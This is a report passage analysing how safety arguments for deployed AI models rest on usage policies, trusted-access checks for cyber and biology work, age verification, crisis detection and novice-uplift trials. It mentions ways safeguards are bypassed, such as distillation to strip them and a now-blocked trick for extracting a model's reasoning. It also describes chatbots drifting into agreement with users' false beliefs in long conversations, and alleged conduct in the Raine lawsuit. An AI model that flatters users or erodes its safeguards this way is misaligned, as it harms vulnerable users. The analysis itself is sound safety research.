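If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to stop the equipment at any time, and that limits on speed, force and similar quantities work independently of the model. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. These requirements are close to an ODD with a fallback, and an inspector could check them on a factory floor.

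OpenAI and Google are less specific than Anthropic about human oversight. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and medicine "without human review", and restrict tailored professional advice. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires "human supervision" of automated decisions that harm people's rights in similar areas. A manager who looks at monthly totals could claim to be supervising, but Anthropic's wording would let an auditor ask who reviewed a particular recommendation and when.

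The text of a usage policy is weak evidence of what people do. It gives the company grounds to cut off a customer and probably influences large businesses whose lawyers read it, but it won't deter a criminal gang.

Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications in advance. It then dropped this requirement and said it would look for violations with automated and manual methods instead. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, including law enforcement and national security uses, and services that give other people direct access to its models. For most other products, OpenAI may learn what a customer is doing only after the customer has started.

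### Promises that customers make

All three companies pass some duties to the developers who build on their models. Anthropic makes developers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require developers to follow Google's usage policy and to offer their products only in approved regions. This makes sense because a developer usually knows its users better than the model provider does. But the provider then depends on checks it can't see, run by a company that may lose money by turning users away.

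A customer's promise can be much more detailed where the risk is higher. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation that wants fewer restrictions on biological work has to:

- confirm that everything in its application is true, and report any changes
- use the access only for the research that OpenAI approved
- name someone to oversee the access and watch for threats from insiders
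- tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access
- cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

The named person and the 24-hour deadline could help prevent harm, because someone close to the laboratory may notice a problem before OpenAI does. OpenAI would need to verify that this person exists and does the job. The last promise mainly determines who pays after harm occurs. It may make an established university more careful, but a shell company could sign the same clause with no assets at risk.

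### Who gets access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both check customers more thoroughly before relaxing safeguards for cybersecurity. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three access tiers, each with its own eligibility checks, features and safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported weaknesses | Authorised attacks on systems, including writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
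| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs a credential such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

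Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but if they ask it to write an exploit, Anthropic's filters send the request to one of its Opus models. Approved customers can use Mythos 5.1, with safeguards that depend on their tier. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier.

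OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red for GPT-6.2 Astra. After a company is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it must also be switched on for each request. The rest of the company's traffic keeps the standard safeguards.

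Both companies also try to stop approved customers from giving access to people the companies haven't checked. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use. Anthropic will consider services in which the approved firm's staff use Claude and give clients only the finished work, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that clients can prompt themselves.

Software enforces some of these conditions. If a Red Team customer exceeds its limit of 75 users in Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, every workspace loses its special access until the number comes down. For other conditions, Anthropic relies on customers' statements. Red Team customers attest that they do background checks and control outbound network connections, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. The user limit provides much stronger evidence for the safety argument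 than the attestations do, although the approval of tests is what distinguishes the bank's testers from the gang.

### How much the checks reduce risk

Suppose that $a$ malicious people apply for a tier and the provider mistakenly approves a share $m$ of them. Each has a chance $s_0$ of causing harm with the standard safeguards and a higher chance $s_1$ with the reduced ones. Those who fail the check can still use the standard version, so the expected number who cause harm is

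$$a\,\big[m\,s_1 + (1-m)\,s_0\big]$$

With invented values of $a = 100$, $m = 5\%$, $s_0 = 1\%$ and $s_1 = 20\%$, this is

$$100 \times (0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01) = 1.95$$

Without the programme the number would be 1, and if the provider relaxed the safeguards for everyone it would be 20. The checks avoid most of that extra risk, but the programme still nearly doubles the harm from this group, so the provider has to argue that the benefit to defenders outweighs the added harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks aren't expected to prevent all misuse.

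The argument depends heavily on $m$, and neither company's description of its programme includes an estimate of it. The companies could estimate it by paying testers to apply with false documents or invented firms. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI didn't say in its notice whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

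An identity check is also little evidence of who is using the account a month later, or what they now intend. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a qualifying physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. The key doesn't help against an approved user who decides to attack someone.

### Monitoring and bans

To detect that user, the provider needs to see what people do with the model. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, but organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Automated safeguards still check for misuse, but the customer does any human review by default. This protects confidential work, but if the customer is misusing the model, the reviewer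 may be a colleague of the suspect.

Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months:

| | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 3% | 11% |

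These figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules on a large scale. They are a much weaker measure of how often people break those rules, because the number of bans depends on both how much misuse occurs and how much of it Anthropic detects. Bans could have risen because misuse rose, because detection improved, or because Anthropic became less careful about whom it banned. The higher success rate of appeals is some evidence that Anthropic became less careful. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, about 1.2 million people or organisations wrongly lost their accounts, though that estimate is probably too high because innocent users have more reason to appeal.

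Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so a reader can't tell how many accounts it banned for hacking. Some of the banned accounts may have belonged to people in unsupported countries, or to fake customers who opened thousands of accounts at once to copy the model's abilities. The definition of a banned account may also have changed. Anthropic (2025) described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, while Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and supported-region rules.

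Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses a small subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026: 832 banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds of them had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. But Anthropic chose these accounts because it knew enough about them to study their techniques, so attackers who left few traces are probably underrepresented, and those it never caught are missing.

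Providers use several methods to find violations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and user reports. Of the 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material that Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Even with this breakdown, it is unclear whether new material is rarer or just harder to detect.

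Providers sometimes first learn of misuse from another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and other scams, and says that the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Cooperation succeeded in this case, but the need for a lead suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring hadn't been enough to start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation, in which case no single provider sees the whole plan.

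A ban is also only a temporary obstacle to someone who can open another account. Clymer and colleagues propose testing bans separately. A provider could have its own testers break the rules from ordinary-looking accounts, then record how many it catches, how much they achieve before being caught and how long they take to return. A regulator would learn more from the results than from the total number of bans.

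### Models with downloadable weights

Enforcement largely stops once a provider releases a model's weights. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can accept a licence that prohibits cyberattacks and then ignore it. The provider doesn't see the requests, has no account to suspend and can't recall the copies. A company that hosts the model for others can still monitor its own customers, but an attacker can avoid that company.

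The developer of such a model therefore has to rely mainly on an inability argument, which may still work if the model was tested without its safeguards and with the tools and further training an attacker could add. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can warn people and stop distributing it, but has no equivalent of Waymo's change to its approved scope of operation.

Providers that keep their weights private have a related problem, distillation, in which someone trains another model on their model's outputs. OpenAI restricts this partly because the new model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's developer platform now also prevents new customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation while preserving Claude's record of its reasoning, which had been a way to extract that reasoning. Accounts that already existed when Fable 5.1 came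 out are exempt until later models.

### A customer that refuses the limits

Relying on a provider to enforce limits also means assuming that it can withstand losing the customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the department wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors on Pentagon work.

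Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of 14 October, Bot Mutiny had seen neither a government response nor a decision on the request.

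According to Press Rundown, the majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude integrated into its systems a national-security risk. Such disputes complicate safety arguments, because a provider can enforce its limits only if it can adjust the model's filters or withdraw access. An army may reasonably not want a supplier to be able to disable its software during an operation. But if the provider gives up that control, its safety argument has to rely on the army's rules and oversight, which outsiders may be unable to inspect.

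Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the customer. Its safety argument can therefore still exclude the uses they prohibit for models it supplies directly, but the limits don't prevent the department from buying a different model for the same purpose.

Providers can also agree to exceptions. Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor the restrictions by contract to the legal powers of certain government customers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, but requires human judgement over the use of force. Anyone who cites the public policy in a safety case should therefore state whether any customer has different terms.

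Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, Good Morning America reported that the Trump administration had banned non-US users from Anthropic's most advanced models (*Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model*). The government later lifted these export controls, according to digit.fyi.

### Legitimate users who can't get in

Stricter checks reduce $m$, but they also exclude people with good reasons to use the model. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled they are. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and rejects applicants under 18.

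Biologists have had similar problems. When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, it said Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries, so these researchers would have to use its Opus models for the time being. The company has since enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme developed with the US government. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" and offers relief from them only to select institutions.

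Better filters can reduce the number of people who need special permission. Anthropic says its latest biology filters for Fable trigger on harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than those that launched with Fable 5. Where possible, improving filters seems preferable to checking more customers' identities, because the people who benefit don't have to prove anything.

The checks can also wrongly reject legitimate users. On OpenAI's forum, a security researcher wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that OpenAI had rejected their application even though they passed the identity check, and that Anthropic had accepted them immediately. One complaint can't show how common such errors are, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

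Applicants must also provide sensitive information. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity verification includes a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use. If a provider also retains conversations about unpatched weaknesses, it may hold both a list of security researchers and a record of what they have found. These records would be valuable to an attacker, so the safety argument for a trusted-access programme should cover their security.

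### When a policy is evidence

If something makes a prohibited use difficult, or the provider would probably notice and stop it before serious harm, a policy against that use is evidence that it won't occur. One way to judge a rule is to ask what would happen if a customer broke it.

If a Red Team customer in Claude Console added a seventy-sixth user, software would remove the customer's access. A safety case can cite this limit and a test showing that the software works. Anthropic would probably not find out if a clinic stopped reviewing Claude's treatment recommendations, because the review happens in the clinic and isn't recorded in the conversation. Unless someone audits the clinic's records, the rule requiring review mostly determines who is to blame, and the safety case should treat the review as an unsupported assumption, even if the clinic signed a contract requiring it.

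Anthropic enforces the rule against attacking systems without permission partly through filters and partly through customer checks. For ordinary users of Fable 5.1, filters block much of the relevant help regardless of what the user has promised, so Anthropic can measure how well they work. For an approved testing firm, Anthropic relaxes the filters and relies more on the firm's identity, its record and its confirmation that each test is authorised. These checks may be enough to argue that misuse will be rare among approved firms, but not that it won't happen. Where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the provider needs safeguards that still work when a customer has lied.

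## Assumptions about users: minors, people in crisis and novices

Anthropic and OpenAI check the identity of customers who want fewer safeguards, but almost anyone else can use a chatbot without proving anything about themselves. An argument that a chatbot is safe for the general public therefore depends on unverified assumptions about its users. These may include that users are adults or supervised by one, that they are well enough to judge an answer, and that they know enough to ask the right question. Arguments about misuse, by contrast, often assume that people without training won't manage to do anything dangerous with the answers they get.

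### Children and teenagers

When a company tests its chatbot only on adults' questions, the results apply to children only if children ask similar questions and can safely use the same answers. For example, a correct adult dose of a medicine can harm a ten-year-old.

Children are a large group of users. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Of the children who had used any kind of AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

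The company also can't assume that a parent is watching. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey from autumn 2025, found that 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did. Common Sense Media found that 44% of children had never had a parent talk to them about using AI safely. Of the children who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, only a third told a trusted adult. A company that waits for parents to complain will therefore miss most of these cases.

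### How ChatGPT checks ages

A government-funded Australian project tested products that check people's ages. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation* (2025) distinguishes several methods:

- **Age verification** relies on a known date of birth, for example from a passport.
- **Age estimation** uses physical or behavioural features, such as a face or voice, to work out how old someone probably is.
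- **Age inference** uses other facts about a person, such as patterns in their online activity.

ChatGPT combines all of these. Since August 2026 it has had a mode called ChatGPT for Teens, with extra filters and parental controls, for users aged 13 to 17. An account goes through the following steps:

1. The user gives a date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone who says they are between 13 and 17 automatically gets the teen mode.
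2. A model estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI calls this "age prediction", although it is inference in the Australian terms. The model's signals include the age of the account, the times of day when someone uses it, the general topics they discuss and the age they stated.
3. If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teen mode, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. In OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company said it would also choose the safer experience when it wasn't confident.
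4. An adult whom the model has misclassified can appeal through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

This is better than a box that says "I am over 18", because a teenager who lies at the first step may still end up in the teen mode. But each step can misclassify a minor as an adult, which removes protections, or an adult as a minor, which forces the adult to accept the restrictions or hand over a selfie or ID.

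### How often the checks are wrong

OpenAI's model at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week, so the model would have misclassified about 12 million of them if that rate applied to all. OpenAI replied that the model performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The figure emerged during a dispute over a planned "adult mode" for erotic chats. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan.

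Much less is known about how often the model mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that it put some adults in teen mode, but gives no rate.

Better figures exist for Persona's selfie check. The Australian testers sent it photographs of people whose ages they knew, and Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) gives the results for a threshold of 18:

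| Actual age | Share judged to be 18 or over | Share judged to be under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5% | 95% |
| 15 | 10% | 90% |
| 16 | 34% | 66% |
| 17 | 53% | 47% |
| 18 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 75% | 25% |
| 21 | 96% | 4% |

The selfie check was about as informative as a coin flip for 17-year-olds. It also wrongly passed 23% of minors with the darkest skin tones and 14% of those with the lightest, so a safety argument that quotes only the average would overstate the protection for some children.

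The errors at the two steps add up. Suppose that age prediction misses a share $m$ of the minors who give an adult's date of birth, that a share $t$ of those it catches try the selfie check, and that a share $s$ of these pass. The share who end up with the adult version is

$$m + (1-m)\,t\,s$$

With $m$ = 12% and $s$ = 53%, this is 59% if every 17-year-old who is caught tries the selfie, and 21% if only one in five does. For 15-year-olds it is 21% even if all of them try. A company that reported only the 12% would leave out the teenagers who get through the appeals process, which exists to help adults.

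This calculation probably makes the selfie check look less reliable than it is. The testers ran Persona in spring 2025 and deliberately used no buffer, so anyone whose estimated age was at least 18 passed. They concluded that reliable use requires a buffer of at least two or three years, so that only people who appear to be at least 20 or 21 pass on a selfie alone and others have to show ID. Age Assurance Technology Trial calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact limit without either errors or a buffer.

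A large buffer helps a great deal. Under the "Challenge 25" rule, people pass only if they appear to be at least 25. When the US standards agency NIST tested algorithms under this rule, the best one had a false positive rate of 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But many people in their late teens and early twenties would have to prove their age with a document.

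### What happens when a teenager claims to be an adult

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen mode launched. Accounts that testers registered as adults never switched to teen mode during many days of use, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

Age prediction may be unusually likely to miss testers posing as minors, because someone working through a list of prompts during office hours doesn't behave much like a child. But a direct statement of age is easy to detect, and a system that ignores it has a serious gap.

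The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version. But a ban would have the same weakness as the teen mode, because OpenAI would have to identify teenagers to exclude them, and those registered as adults would keep the version with the fewest protections.

The developer's argument would be safer if it depended less on age. Protections against the most serious harms, such as encouragement of self-harm, can apply to everybody, leaving age checks mainly for material that is acceptable for adults, such as violent fiction. A 17-year-old who gets past the checks would then see unsuitable content but still have the more important safeguards. The developer should also measure the errors directly. The Australian project tested products with pupils in schools and with people who posed as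 ordinary customers, and a chatbot company could do something similar with teenagers whose parents had agreed. This testing is more necessary for products such as AI toys, whose users may be too young to say that something is wrong.

### People in crisis

Safety tests often check whether a model gives an acceptable answer to a single message. This assumes that the message is enough to reveal the danger. It also assumes the user can recognise a bad answer and ignore it, which is hard for someone who is suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality.

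Suppose a user writes on Monday that nothing matters any more and asks on Tuesday how to find a new home for their dog. The second message is harmless on its own, but after the first it may be a sign that the person is preparing to die, and advice about animal shelters would not address that risk.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users showed such signs in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, and by September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than a billion, as the Youth AI Safety Institute notes. The last column below assumes the shares have stayed the same, which may not be true.

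| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

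The rows can overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The figures are not evidence that ChatGPT caused these problems, since any product with this many users will have many who are ill. But given these figures, it is unreasonable to treat crises as rare exceptions that testing can ignore.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these numbers a lot. To see why, suppose that 0.15% of users really are at risk and that a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag

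$$0.0015 \times 0.9 + 0.9985 \times 0.001 \approx 0.235\%$$

of users, which is more than half as many again as the true share, and about 43% of the flagged users would not be at risk. At a billion users, this would be about a million false alarms a week. Such mistakes matter if the company acts on them. In its early plans for age prediction, OpenAI said that it might involve law enforcement in rare cases when a young user was in acute distress.

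Telling people not to use a chatbot for emotional support is unlikely to solve the problem. In February 2026, one in ten American adults said they used chatbots this way (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), as did one in five of those under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A developer that excludes emotional support from its intended uses excludes something a large share of its customers already do.

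### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. The company said parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer.

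Even if replies do not become less reliable as a conversation goes on, a longer conversation has more replies that can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is then about 0.5% in a five-reply test and 26% in a 300-reply conversation.

The risk is much higher if the model degrades during a long conversation. If the failure rate rises to 1 in 200 after the first 100 replies, the chance of at least one failure in 300 replies is about 67%. The five-reply test would still give 0.5%, because it ends before the rate changes.

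Several things could cause a rise. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so hundreds of messages in an intimate or despairing tone may influence it more than its training on short examples. If it has agreed with a user's false belief twenty times, agreeing again is the most natural continuation. By contrast, a filter that reads only the latest message misses the earlier ones that reveal the danger.

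The safety argument should therefore include conversation length as a condition, much as Drive Pilot's permit includes a speed limit. Conversation length is easy to measure, unlike the user's state of mind. A company that has tested conversations of up to 50 messages could suggest starting a new conversation at that point, but someone in distress may feel rejected, so it would be better to test longer conversations.

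In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. It also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. OpenAI chose the first set for its difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give a valid estimate of how many get a bad answer.

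Later tests of the teen mode were less encouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the institute thought it should have. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the institute used different prompts and its own standard for a good answer. But a developer's own score may be a poor guide to how an outside assessor would judge the product.

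### Alerts that need a history

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including notifications to parents when a linked teenager may be in serious danger. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent got an alert. Fowler, who took part in this work, describes conversations about self-harm that lasted between 15 minutes and an hour (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

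Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teenager says. If this is right, OpenAI's system avoids judging each message in isolation but would miss a child whose first conversation is already an emergency. A developer could use two triggers, one for a single very serious message and one for a gradual pattern.

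The institute gets part of its funding from the AI industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but it also advocates for stricter protection of children. Its results would be more convincing if an independent team replicated them.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. As 404 Media reports, they allege that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note, ignored his earlier suicide attempts and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. In its court response that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

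These are the claims of opposing parties, not a court's findings, but OpenAI's answer still shows its assumptions. Like Tesla in its argument about Autopilot, OpenAI treats meeting a condition in the terms of use as the user's responsibility. Whether or not this succeeds as a legal defence, it is weak as part of a safety argument, because many teenagers use chatbots without their parents' knowledge.

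Other families have sued. Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, according to Fortune (2025). Neither a settlement nor an inquiry establishes whether a chatbot caused a death.

Since the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI has introduced parental controls and age prediction, revised its rules so that ChatGPT shouldn't suggest to minors that it has feelings for them, and announced extra notifications about eating disorders. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person, although it refused explicit sexual roleplay.

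### Novices who don't know what to ask

A healthy adult can also get poor results from a good model. Unlike doctors, most patients don't know which symptoms matter when they describe a case to a chatbot, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong. A safety argument based on medical exam questions assumes that neither problem makes much difference, since an exam question already contains the relevant facts.

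Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a response, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

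| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group. They named conditions correctly at most 34.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models alone.

The conversations show how accuracy was lost. Some participants left out important symptoms. In other cases, the model suggested a relevant condition along with several wrong ones, and the participant picked a wrong one or ignored the suggestion. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

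This resembles the truck that doesn't recognise heavy snow. For the advice to work, the user has to supply the facts, the model has to interpret them correctly and the user has to act on the right part of the answer. A test of the model alone covers only the middle step. The Oxford team also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, but these did not predict how real people would fail. A company that tests its health chatbot on simulated patients because they are cheaper may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

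The participants were acting out scenarios. A person with a real headache may pay more attention and describe it better, or may be too frightened to do either. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, which could help a lot. But better medical knowledge alone can't help much with naming conditions, because the models already got 95% of them right when given all the facts. A company that wants to claim improvement should repeat the trial with ordinary people and its current model, and should measure what those people decide to do at the end.

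### Novices who want dangerous help

When developers assess misuse, they worry that a model will help novices cause serious harm. An expert in virology may gain little from a chatbot, but far more people lack that training, and a model that could replace it would greatly increase the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. The hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers only misuse by novices, partly for this reason.

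Researchers measure this "uplift" with randomised trials. They give one group a model and another only the internet, and compare how well each does on tasks that stand in for parts of the dangerous work. In a small trial that Anthropic described in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts then scored the plans. The group without a model averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about two and a half times the score without a model. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk.

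Even with a good plan, building a working weapon takes practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues studied this practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for up to eight weeks on standard tasks chosen because they require similar skills. Half could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet.

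Only 5.2% of people with a model and 6.6% of those without one completed the core series of tasks. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range, 0.74 to 2.6, included both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with a model to 6 points higher, so the trial can't rule out that a model would nearly double the completion rate. But it is evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 model could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months.

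In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets for which expert results were available. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards.

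The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, as in the Oxford trial. Testing a health chatbot alone therefore overstates its benefit to patients, and testing a model alone for misuse may overstate the danger from beginners. A developer might be tempted to rely on this gap and argue that novices will fail because they can't use the model well.

That would be a risky assumption, since companies are working hard to make it false. They want models that ask for missing facts, notice a user's mistakes and guide people through unfamiliar tasks, because these abilities would help the patients in the Oxford trial, but they would also help a novice in a laboratory. Several newer generations of models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, have also replaced those used in the trials, and participants had little reason to be as persistent as someone who wanted to kill people.

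An inability argument based on these trials should therefore name the models tested and expire when a substantially better one comes out. A laboratory trial takes months, so the developer may have to decide about a new model before the results are in. Until then, it can use faster tests of the model alone, which are more likely to overestimate the risk here. It can also rely on filters and access checks rather than the user's inexperience.

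## Languages, images and speech that the evidence does not cover

A safety argument can rely more safely on filters than on users' inexperience, but the developer still needs to know which inputs the filters work on. Developers have mostly built their filters, safety training and tests around English text, while their products accept almost anything a person can type, say or upload.

The evidence covers only some languages, and nobody records that limit. A model learns Bengali during pretraining, the first stage of training, because its enormous collection of text includes some. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, trace the problem to a later stage, when the developer uses far fewer languages to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The product can then converse in Bengali with any user who tries it,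 though its developer has no evidence about its safety in that language.

Safety research is also biased toward English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. Over that period, the yearly gap between the number of English-only papers and all others grew from 5 to 83. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so a reader could easily miss that the results applied only to English.

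Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little digital text exists in it. Bengali usually counts as low-resource, even though it has about 230 million native speakers.

### How large the gap is

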